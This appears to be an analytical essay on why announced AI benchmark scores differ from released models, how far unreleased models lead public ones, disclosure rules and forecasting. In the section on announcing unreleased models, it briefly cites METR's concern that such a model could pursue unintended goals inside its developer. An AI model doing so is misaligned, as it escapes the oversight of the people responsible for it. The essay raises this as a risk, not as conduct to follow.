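The names of the settings are misleading when comparing the two versions. In December, "low" referred to the number of attempts, but for the released model it refers to how long the model reasons. Nobody has tested the two versions at matching settings.

At medium effort, the released model also failed to answer seven of the 100 tasks, which ARC Prize marked wrong. Even if it had solved all seven, it would have scored 60%, well below the cheaper December result. At high effort it answered only 37, 82% of them correctly. ARC Prize kept this result off its leaderboard because the model tended to finish the easier tasks first. So the released o3 could have been considerably better at high effort than at medium, but this test can't establish by how much.

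The December costs are estimates, because OpenAI never sold the version that ARC Prize tested. ARC Prize multiplied the number of tokens by the price of a related model, and in December 2025 it switched from o1-pro's price to o3-pro's lower one. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), written before the switch, put the low-compute setting at $200 per task, compared with $26 after it. For comparison, ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task.

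OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 differed from the announced version in five ways. It was a different model, could process images as well as text, and had less test-time compute. OpenAI had also adjusted it for chat and other products. The announced version had been trained on 75% of the public training tasks for ARC-AGI-1, while the released one had not been trained on them directly. That training was legitimate because ARC Prize scored the model on other tasks, but practice with the format probably helped. ARC Prize did not test a version without this training in December, so outsiders cannot tell how many points each difference took off the score.

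The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* adds that the released model was smaller, but this is less certain. ARC Prize wrote, in a post quoted by Business Ghana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, that the "compute tiers" were smaller, which may refer only to the computing power used for each answer.

The released o3 fell short of the December scores, but at medium effort it was still the strongest publicly available model that ARC Prize had tested.

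### o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath, which Epoch AI developed with funding from OpenAI, consists of hundreds of original mathematics problems that typically take a researcher in the field several hours each. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI owns the 300 core problems and can see most of them with their solutions, while Epoch AI holds back the rest.

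OpenAI announced in December that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems on a math benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Most rival models scored around 2%. On 18 April, two days after the release, Epoch AI published a score of about 10% for the released model, according to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025).

Dataconomy reported that the results OpenAI published in December already included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's 10%. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said that o3 got above 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", and most people remembered only that higher score.

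Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used more test-time compute, a different set of problems, or a more powerful scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and manages its work). The change of model could also explain the difference.

| Possible cause | Is it established? | How much of the drop it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| More test-time compute in December | Yes, OpenAI confirmed it | Probably most of it |
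| A different model | Yes, OpenAI confirmed it | Perhaps little on this test |
| Different problems, 180 in the older set and 290 in the newer | Yes, since the newer set dates from February 2025 | Probably not most of it |
| A more powerful scaffold in December | No, Epoch AI only suggested it | Unknown |

The lower December score is the best evidence about what caused the 15-point drop, because it came from the announced model and roughly equals the released model's score. If OpenAI obtained it with ordinary settings, the extra computing power explains most of the drop, rather than the change of model. On ARC-AGI-1, however, the announced o3 scored more than 20 points above the released one with only 6 attempts per task, so the model itself, or its training on similar puzzles, probably mattered more there.

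There is a limit to how much the new problems could have lowered the score. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If Epoch AI kept the original 180 in the larger set, a model that solved the same 45 and none of the new ones would still have scored over 15%.

Epoch AI's later experiments with GPT-5 show how much a score can vary while the model stays the same. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 25% with a limit of 100,000 tokens per problem and 29% with a limit ten times as high. It exceeded the smaller limit on only 3% of problems, so chance must explain part of the difference. Over 32 runs, GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems at least once. A user who doesn't know the answers can't simply pick the successful attempts, but a good method of choosing among attempts can recover some of that improvement.

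Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said during a livestream that month that the released o3 was "more optimized for real-world use cases" and for speed, and might therefore perform differently on benchmarks. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised* quotes Zhou as saying that the changes also made the model cheaper to run and more useful in general. The changes are reasonable for a product, since few customers would pay thousands of dollars for the answer to one puzzle, but they don't justify treating the December scores as the released model's scores. On FrontierMath, o3 scored lower than o4-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day.

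### How long the public waited for the announced scores

o3's release ended the release gap, but not the capability lag. The first generally available models to match its announced scores came out between three and eight months later.

| Announced o3 score | First generally available match | Date in 2025 | Lag in days | Cost of using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 | Gemini 3 Pro, 75% | 18 November | 333 | $0.49 per task |
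| 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 90.5% | 11 December | 356 | $11.64 per task |
| 25.2% on FrontierMath | ChatGPT agent, 27.4% | 17 July | 209 | From $20 a month, for 40 messages |
| 25.2% on FrontierMath, without web search | GPT-5, 25% to 27% | 7 August | 230 | Free in ChatGPT, with limits |

On ARC-AGI-1, the public models released in the meantime scored well below 87.5%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5* lists 66% for GPT-5 and 67% for xAI's Grok 4. Even o3-pro, a version of o3 that thinks for longer, which OpenAI (2025) released in June, scored 59%.

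OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Pro available to all API developers on the day it announced the model (*Introducing GPT‑5.2*, 2025). ARC Prize, quoted by Willison, verified the model's 90.5% score and estimated that it was about 390 times as efficient as the version of o3 that OpenAI had announced, which cost about $4,500 per task.

The lag for the 87.5% score could be a week shorter. In November 2025, before customers could buy it, a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored exactly 87.5% at a presumed cost of $44.26 per task. Google began selling the model on 4 December, 349 days after the o3 announcement, and the lag ended then if the released version was as good as the preview. That is not a safe assumption after o3, and according to a note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the model would need retesting once it was released.

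ARC Prize warned in December 2024 that o3 was not yet economical, but advised readers to plan for such abilities to compete with human work fairly soon. The o3 announcement was about right as a guide to what would be affordable in a year, but anyone who expected to buy the same ability in spring 2025 would have been badly wrong.

For FrontierMath, the date depends on which tools a model may use. ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer, belonged to the same family as o3, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) gives its average score as 27.4% over 16 attempts at each problem, in a test that OpenAI ran and Epoch AI graded. The agent solved 14 problems that no other model in Epoch AI's records had solved, and Epoch AI thought web search was the reason. In Epoch AI's own test, GPT-5 reached 25% at medium effort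 and 27% at high effort without searching the web, so it is the fairer match.

ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 were not available to everyone on the same terms. At launch, the agent was unavailable in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. Under the message limit for Plus subscribers, giving it all 290 problems once would have taken more than seven months. OpenAI expected free users to wait a few more days for GPT-5's full reasoning abilities.

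OpenAI had also published a score of at least 25% for o3-mini, a smaller model it released before o3, but Epoch AI measured 11%. Using developers' own scores would therefore make the calculated lag much shorter.

Newer FrontierMath scores cannot refine these estimates because they are not comparable with scores from before June 2026, when Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). The best models have since reached 99% on ARC-AGI-1 and 100% on the hardest part of the corrected FrontierMath.

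### Two versions of Mythos Preview

o3 became weaker on these tests between its announcement and its release. Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model for vetted organisations, became stronger between its first outside tests and its launch. Some testers had a checkpoint from February or March 2026, while the partners in Project Glasswing got a later one on 7 April.

AISI, the British government's AI security institute, tested both versions on simulated cyberattacks. One simulation is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take human experts about 20 hours. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the early version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and the launch version in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the launch version would lead by at least that much almost one time in five even if the two were equally capable. But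 AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the launch version also completed a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

The existence of two versions caused a public misunderstanding. Some people argued that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was generally available. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the early version, which some published comparisons had used, was only slightly better. Other comparisons used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

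Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and estimated that the launch version was roughly 7 months ahead of the earlier trend (90% range: 3 to 13 months), compared with roughly 3 months for GPT-5.5 (90% range: 1 to 5 months). *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* points out that METR also tested the early version, so its published time horizon may understate the capabilities of the model Anthropic's partners received.

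A model's score from before release can be lower or higher than the released version's. Further training tends to improve a model, while making it cheaper to run or adapting it to a product can lower its scores. o1 improved slightly on the AIME between its announcement and its full release. Mythos 5, which replaced Mythos Preview for vetted users in June 2026, scored 36.7% on one test of complete cyberattacks, up from 29.2% for Mythos Preview.

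### What to check in an announced score

Even when the release gap is short, a score may not describe the released product. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) recalls the case of Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025. Meta denied reports that it had published results from an internal version instead of the one it was releasing. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. Readers therefore first need to establish whether the tested version is the released one.

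Readers also need to know which scaffold the tester used. In its September 2026 launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a score of 99.99% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well AI agents adapt to unfamiliar interactive environments. ARC Prize's own test was in line with OpenAI's figure, at 99.9% with a particularly powerful scaffold, but Astra scored only 63% with the benchmark's standard scaffold. That was still the best result of any public model, but customers should expect about 99.9% only if they can use a similarly powerful scaffold.

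The setting has to be one that customers can buy, at a price they would pay. OpenAI said in its post that its scores were the maximum at any level of effort. After publishing the post, it raised a cybersecurity score for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, from 5.5% to 11.5%. It then considered reverting the change because the higher score came from a reasoning level it did not sell for that model.

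Scores can also change after publication, even for models that are already on sale. On the hardest part of FrontierMath, the post first listed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 87.8%, then at 78% and a day later at 83%, while Astra stayed at 97.6%. OpenAI said that results on most tests vary by a few points depending on the checkpoint, scaffold and run. Two Anthropic models gained on a health benchmark, so not every change favoured OpenAI. But a score that moves by almost ten points in an afternoon is a poor basis for choosing between products. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late changes, but wanted companies to report what had changed in the test whenever they revise a score.

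Outsiders can check these details only if the developer publishes them. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy found that Astra's system card did not give the number of test questions behind its hallucination rate, which went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Until someone outside the company has tested the released version at a setting customers can buy, an announced score is evidence only of what the developer can achieve, possibly at a cost no customer would pay.

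## How far unreleased models are ahead of public ones

Outsiders could test o3 four months after OpenAI announced it. Developers also publish results from models that have no release date. Until someone releases a comparable model, these results are among the few public signs of how far ahead a developer is. The clearest example is from a mathematics competition for school students.

### The 2025 mathematical olympiad

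On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI said the model had worked under the same rules as human contestants, who have two sessions of four and a half hours to write complete proofs, without tools or internet access. Its 35 points out of 42 were enough for a gold medal. Three former medallists graded the proofs for OpenAI (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Alexander Wei, the OpenAI researcher who announced the result, said the company did not plan to release anything with this level of mathematical ability "for several months".

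Two days later Google DeepMind (2025) announced the same score for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, and the olympiad's president confirmed it. Researchers tried several public models on the problems, and none scored more than 13 points on its own, while a bronze medal required 19 (Gizmodo). OpenAI released GPT-5 only 19 days after its olympiad announcement, but GPT-5 earned 16 points (38%), even when it chose the best of 32 attempts at each problem.

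That figure comes from *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025), which also showed that public models could do much better with help. Huang and Yang had Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already available, write a solution, look for errors and revise it, and they accepted a solution only if it passed five checks. The procedure solved five of the six problems, so by that standard the capability lag was close to zero.

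The same procedure fell far behind Google's gold-medal model on harder problems. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a paper on that model, compares systems on 30 advanced olympiad-style problems. The gold-medal model scored 65.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro with Huang and Yang's procedure scored 24.8%, and the best model from any other company scored 23.3%. Google DeepMind designed this test, but favourable grading could hardly explain a 40-point difference.

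| System | When the public could use it | Time since OpenAI's announcement | Result on the 2025 olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Huang and Yang's procedure | July 2025 | Almost none | Five of six problems |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | 13 days | Bronze level |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | November 2025 | About 4 months | Five of six problems |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 4 December 2025 | 138 days | Not given at launch |
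| Gemini 3 Deep Think, upgraded | 12 February 2026 | 208 days | Gold level |

DeepSeekMath-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the best candidate for the first public match. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that it solved five of the six problems. On the advanced problems it scored 61.9%, less than four points below Google's model, according to The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble*. Both results needed a lot of test-time compute. For the hardest problems, the model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, then went through up to 16 rounds of revision with 512 new proofs in each. It may also have already seen some solutions, because the olympiad problems had been public for four months and DeepSeek collected its training problems from a competition mathematics website.

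App users waited longer for gold-medal performance. In August, Google released a faster variant of its gold-medal model, sold only on the $250 plan (Willison, 2025, *Deep Think in the Gemini app*). Google gave the full model to a group of mathematicians. In December, *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) described the new version as "building on" the gold-medal variants but did not give an olympiad score for it. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reported gold-medal performance for the February upgrade, which any subscriber to the most expensive plan could use. The lag was about four months for an organisation with enough computers to run DeepSeek's search, and almost seven months for an ordinary subscriber.

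The release gap for OpenAI's own model is harder to establish. OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek said in July that a public release was possible by the end of the year. The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model* reports that he later promised a "much better version" in the coming months and said public releases now need a lot of polish. The experimental model had no product name, and OpenAI intended to release a different version, so no later launch clearly counts as its release.

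In March 2026, a compact model with 30 billion parameters showed the same ability by solving the first five problems of the 2025 olympiad (*Nemotron-Cascade 2*, 2026). At the 2026 olympiad, a system built from three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 30 points, the minimum for gold. With *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) released the two versions that were not already public, along with the training data and code.

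Epoch AI argued that outsiders had learned little from the 2025 results. The experimental models failed on the sixth problem, which required creativity, and solved the fourth and fifth with the same straightforward approach people use. But they also solved the first problem, the easiest for people, and no public model did so on MathArena, a project that tests AI models on new competitions.

OpenAI's staff had little advance notice of the gold medal. Noam Brown, who worked on the model, wrote that people at frontier companies usually know what the best models can do months before anyone else. But this result relied on recently developed techniques and surprised many researchers at OpenAI, so even someone working there in June 2025 might not have predicted it. A company can therefore have a model many months before the public gets an equal one, even if its employees learn what the model can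 do only days before everyone else.

### Research results in 2026

A year later, an unreleased model solved a mathematical problem that had been open for about 90 years. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. It shows that a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down, in finite time. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) attributes the proof to an internal system. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*, reports that the model was more capable than GPT-6 Astra and that about 10,000 agents worked in parallel.

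*OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published 722 more papers by the same unreleased model on 6 October. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, so high running costs alone would not explain why the model was not public. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says only that the company was working to release it responsibly. OpenAI started using the model on the Millennium problems at the start of September, so it had the model at least five weeks before the public.

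| Result | Model | Could the public use it at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points at the 2026 olympiad | Three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra | One of the three; the other two came out with the paper in September |
| Six or seven of ten research problems in the second First Proof test | ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and three models from academic groups | Yes |
| Buckmaster and Alpöge's breakthrough on problems related to Navier–Stokes, 15 August | Claude and OpenAI's Codex, mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, yes; which Claude models they used is unclear |
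| Navier–Stokes proof, 5 September | OpenAI's internal model | No |
| 722 papers, 6 October | The same internal model | No |

Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, made their breakthrough three weeks before OpenAI's proof, after almost a year of work on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's agents needed only 88 hours, but the company launched them after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. Buckmaster complained that OpenAI had started only after information about his team's work reached the company. People are more likely to attempt a problem when they know it can be solved, so the 88 hours may exaggerate what OpenAI would have achieved unprompted.

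The two efforts are still worth comparing. Expert mathematicians made a breakthrough with largely public tools, while the unreleased model reached its proof in days, with far less human work. In this case, the model's advantage was perhaps greater in speed and independence than in the kind of problem it could tackle.

First Proof, a group of mathematicians who test AI on research problems, admits only public models. Lauren Williams, a member of the group at Harvard, told Scientific American that the restriction was necessary for the test to serve the wider community. At least one AI answered six or seven of the ten problems essentially correctly, but the models also produced a lot of worthless material that people had to sort through, which a company leaves out if it publishes only its successes.

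### Estimates of the lead

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to express the insiders' advantage in months. He compared a job at a frontier AI company, with all the private information that comes with it, to a crystal ball that showed him everything he would know some months later. His median guess was that the two would be equally useful for making AI go well if the crystal ball showed him 2.5 months ahead.

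Shlegeris gave several reasons for such a small number. Employees know their own company's secrets but have to wait for news of its competitors, and companies keep some information from their own staff. Companies now release models soon after they finish training and testing them. Insiders also misjudge their own products. The reaction to ChatGPT, for example, surprised even the people who built it. He thought the most valuable private information was about how companies train models to behave safely, followed by early knowledge of what models can do.

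Shlegeris's estimate is similar to the median view of the AI company employees he asked, but he did not survey them formally and said he was not very sure of it. He was also estimating how far behind he himself is. He constantly talks to researchers at AI companies and hears rumours that most people don't, so someone who relies on newspapers and a free chatbot is further behind.

He also mentioned two longer leads. OpenAI finished GPT-4's pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, about seven months before releasing the model in March 2023. It kept o1 secret for about ten months, counting from November 2023, when a project called Q* already existed, to the release of o1-preview. The o1 figure seems to describe how early OpenAI had the method, not a finished model. If training ended in June 2024, as Thompson estimated, the model was ready only about three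 months before its release.

The times at which outside evaluators get access are also evidence of how far ahead unreleased models are, because a developer must have a testable model before it can share one. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used Claude to collect published access times and checked some by hand. METR received a first checkpoint of GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. The British AI security institute got Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch and had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6. Another evaluator, Apollo Research, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most such evaluations.

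| Estimate | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris's crystal ball | An employee has the private information | A well-connected outsider knows something equally useful | 2.5 months |
| GPT-4 | Pretraining ends | Release | About 7 months |
| o1 | The Q* project is known to exist | Release of o1-preview | About 10 months |
| Olympiad result | OpenAI's announcement | First comparable public model | About 4 months |
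| Outside testing, recent models | An evaluator gets a checkpoint | Release, or the end of testing | Mostly 1 to 4 weeks |

These figures measure different things, so the average of the first three, 6.5 months, is not meaningful. Shlegeris's estimate covers many kinds of information, most of them unrelated to test scores. The GPT-4 figure includes months OpenAI spent refining the model, and the o1 figure may include months before the finished model existed. Evaluators' access times give only a minimum, since a company's own staff can use a model long before outsiders test it. The olympiad figure leaves out any time before the announcement and ends with a different company's model.

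The examples are also unrepresentative. People remember GPT-4 and o1 because their secrecy mattered, and many developers never publish how long evaluators had access. Even a correct average gap would soon stop indicating how far ahead unreleased models are because, as Shlegeris points out, two months contain more progress when progress speeds up.

### Competition and automated research

Shlegeris expects the insiders' advantage to shrink in the near term because companies have to release models quickly to keep up with each other. OpenAI could leave GPT-4 unreleased for months when it had a comfortable lead, but he doubts it could do so again.

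Events since then support the part of his argument about competition. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, imagined a leading company called OpenBrain with competitors three to nine months behind it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group judged that the real race was closer, with the top American companies zero to two months apart. These figures measure the gaps between companies, not the gap between internal and public models. But a company a month ahead of its nearest rival loses its advantage if it waits two months to release a model.

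Others expect the internal lead to grow. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) attributes this mainly to models becoming useful for AI research. A company that sells such a model gives its competitors a better research tool, whereas keeping the model speeds up the company's own research and puts its next model further ahead. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes a "winner takes all" dynamic and suggests that companies may gradually reduce public releases, so some systems might only ever be used inside the company that built them.

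So far, companies that use AI heavily in their own work have kept selling it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code (Kwon and Casper, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, 2026). Yet in 2026 Anthropic repeatedly released a public version of its best model on the same day as the restricted one. Developers also need early sales to recover training costs.

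This does not refute the prediction of longer leads, which depends on AI speeding up research far more than it had by early 2026. The AI Futures Project judged at that time that the speed-up was behind the pace of its scenario. Shlegeris accepts both arguments, and expects competition to shorten the lead until one company pulls clearly ahead, perhaps because its models accelerate its research. That company would no longer have to release its models to keep its position. The distance between the leading companies is therefore a better warning sign of longer leads than the length of past release gaps.

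Outsiders could also fall behind even if companies keep releasing models quickly. Companies increasingly sell finished applications, such as research assistants and coding agents, which earn more than direct access to a model. Users of these products see the result but often can't tell what the model did to produce it, so they learn less about the model.

### Announcing a model that nobody can use

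METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that companies should be open about capable models they keep to themselves for months, because an unreleased model can already put the public at risk. Thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, or it could pursue unintended goals while working inside the company. METR also thinks people need time to prepare. For example, someone who knows that AI can produce photorealistic pictures of any scene can be suitably distrustful of images before the tool spreads.

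Delaney and Acharya call the time between internal use and public release an "adaptation buffer". It could give defenders a head start like the one Anthropic's partners got with Mythos Preview, but only if someone outside the company knows about the model. Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview about a month after internal use began, according to Shlegeris, so outside researchers had some idea of its abilities even without access.

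As with Mythos Preview, the main objection is that outsiders have to trust the company. TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* pointed out that nobody could independently test the experimental model until its release, and noted that o3's score on FrontierMath had dropped. A company also chooses which results to announce and when.

Mathematics partly avoids this problem because readers can check a proof without the model that wrote it. OpenAI published its olympiad proofs and released the Navier–Stokes proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A correct proof shows that the system can produce one, which is stronger evidence than a test score that outsiders cannot check. But it does not show how often the system fails, how much help it had or what the proof cost to produce. In October OpenAI addressed some of this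 by publishing the number of problems attempted, estimates of the computing power used and ten summaries of the model's reasoning.

Disclosure can also do harm. METR acknowledges that secrecy gives a model some protection from theft, and it does not want companies to announce every dangerous ability immediately. It compares responsible disclosure to how security researchers handle software flaws: they warn the people who can fix a flaw before they publish the details. A company could tell a government about a model's hacking skills months before telling the public.

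Announcing the olympiad result served public understanding better than silence would have. Wei stated what the model had done, under which rules, and that nothing as capable would be on sale for several months. A reader who understood this would have known that AI could win a gold medal and would not have expected GPT-5 to do it. Without the announcements from OpenAI and Google, that reader would have seen only public models falling short of bronze, and could reasonably have concluded that AI was far from gold.

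### What the law requires

Few laws require companies to tell the public about models they use only internally. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, both explicitly cover internal use. According to Kwon and Casper, both laws require companies to summarise the risks of that use every quarter, but the summaries are confidential. Officials do not automatically get the underlying test data, and neither law provides for independent verification.

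| Law | What it requires for internal use | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Quarterly risk summaries; incident reports within 15 days; protection for whistleblowers | No register of the companies covered; key terms such as "extensively" undefined |
| New York's RAISE Act, as signed | Quarterly risk summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; registration of developers | No protection for whistleblowers; the register lists companies, not their internal models |
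| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A general safety framework; reports of serious incidents | Detailed model reports due only when a model goes on the market; companies judge which changes are important enough for a new assessment |

The EU's AI Act addresses internal use less directly than the American state laws do. Kwon and Casper think it probably applies when a company puts a system into service for its own use, unless the system serves only scientific research. That exemption is untested, and it may or may not cover an AI model that helps to build the next one. A bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand code and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But it could be enforced only after an external release, and officials would need to know which company to ask.

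Quarterly summaries can also arrive too late to reveal how far unreleased models are ahead. If a company starts using a model internally just after filing one summary and releases it ten weeks later, the public gets the model before the next summary is due.

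## How announcements move forecasts

Forecasters have to decide how much weight to give a result from a model that only its developer can test. In December 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, was collecting forecasts for the end of 2025 when OpenAI announced o3, 117 days before releasing it. Some people had already answered, and others answered knowing o3's scores, so the two groups' forecasts can be compared.

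### The survey

In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) surveyed 421 people, recruited through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced o3 on its 21st day. Respondents could skip any question.

These forecasters followed AI closely. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in the field, though mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their forecasts are therefore weak evidence of how the wider public reacts to an announcement.

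Five questions asked for the best score that any AI system would reach on a benchmark by the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Score in o3's announcement | Median forecast, all respondents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; an expert's solution scores 1) | 0.6 | None | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
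| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | None | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | None | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 2% | 24%, as the survey counted it | 40% | 40.7% |

### Forecasts before and after o3

The o3 announcement had its clearest effect on forecasts for FrontierMath. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was about 30% below the outcome before the announcement and about 10% above the outcome afterwards. These figures must be percentage points, because o3's score of 24% had already exceeded the early median, according to Binksmith and colleagues. The median therefore rose from roughly 11% to roughly 50%.

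The overall median of 40% was almost exactly right only because the survey mixed two groups that erred in opposite directions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* ranks 138 people who answered before o3 was announced and 275 who answered afterwards. The survey would have shown that forecasters badly underestimated progress in mathematics if it had closed on 19 December, and a moderate overestimate if it had opened two days later.

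The announcement still made the typical forecast much better, cutting its error from 30 points to 10. By December 2025, the late respondents had proved much closer than the early ones, though they may have looked gullible in April, when Epoch AI measured the released o3 at about 10%.

Part of their remaining error may have arisen because the 24% came from OpenAI's own test, while the organisers settled the question with Epoch AI's results, which are often lower. Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was 18.7%. Scaling down the late median of 50% in the same proportion gives 39%, slightly below the outcome.

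Forecasters who answered the survey after the announcement were also more likely to rank near the top. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who answered before it, came 8th among early respondents but 41st overall. The top 41 therefore included 8 of the 138 early respondents (6%) and 33 of the 275 late ones (12%). If timing made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Late respondents also had a few more weeks of other news, but those weeks were a small part of the year they were forecasting.

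The table's medians for the other benchmarks combine early and late respondents. These medians were too low on all three benchmarks for which OpenAI had announced no o3 score, although only slightly on RE-Bench. The largest miss was on Cybench. The organisers did not know that the American AI safety institute had measured o1 at 45%, so they told respondents that the record was 35%. Some respondents also expected companies to avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores, which might attract scrutiny.

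The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, and o3's score of 71.7% may have contributed. Binksmith and colleagues did not count that score, which they understood to be the best of five attempts at each problem. The best score they did count was 62%, at the end of December. But some respondents started from about 72% and reasoned that benchmarks saturate quickly from there.

### Other reasons for the jump

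The early and late medians come from different people, so the announcement may not explain the whole difference between them. In the survey's last days, *Predict 2025 AI capabilities (by Sunday)* (2025) was still asking readers to recruit public intellectuals who write about AI. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave higher forecasts for FrontierMath, so the median would have risen somewhat if they made up a larger share of late respondents than of early ones.

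Other news arrived while the survey was open, including the release of the full o1 on 5 December. The organisers also updated the reference scores in the questionnaire several weeks after the survey opened. Late respondents could then see o3's result next to the question, even if they had missed the announcement. The jump therefore reflects the combined effect of the news and this reminder.

None of this is likely to explain most of the roughly 40-point rise. OpenAI then announced a score 13 points above the early median, so anyone who believed the announcement had to forecast at least that score. The announcement set no such minimum for the other benchmarks, so a change in who answered could explain much more of any difference there.

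### Which systems count

Forecasters also need to know whether an unreleased model can settle the question. AI Digest's rules, reproduced in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, allow any AI system, released or not, that works within "realistic deployment constraints" and has no unfair advantage over people. The computing power for a task must not cost more than paying a person to do it equally well. Because of that limit, the organisers estimated o3's qualifying score on FrontierMath at 24%, instead of the 25.2% OpenAI had announced.

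A cost limit can exclude more results than a release requirement would. o3's 87.5% score on ARC-AGI-1, which the survey didn't ask about, would not have counted under the cost limit because o3 cost about 900 times as much per task as ARC Prize had paid people.

Manifold, a prediction market website, copied the FrontierMath question. In a prediction market, people buy shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price is an estimate of the event's probability. The highest original answer range was 30% to 100%, and at one point traders gave it an 89% probability. Manifold had to open a second market with finer ranges.

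According to one trader, Manifold settled the first market when OpenAI announced that o3-mini had scored 32% with OpenAI's own scaffold. Another trader objected that this was more than double Epoch AI's score and that companies have a strong incentive to inflate their results. The first trader replied that the question was about AI systems, which include their scaffolds. Both positions are reasonable, because OpenAI's score shows what a developer can achieve and Epoch AI's is closer to what customers can expect.

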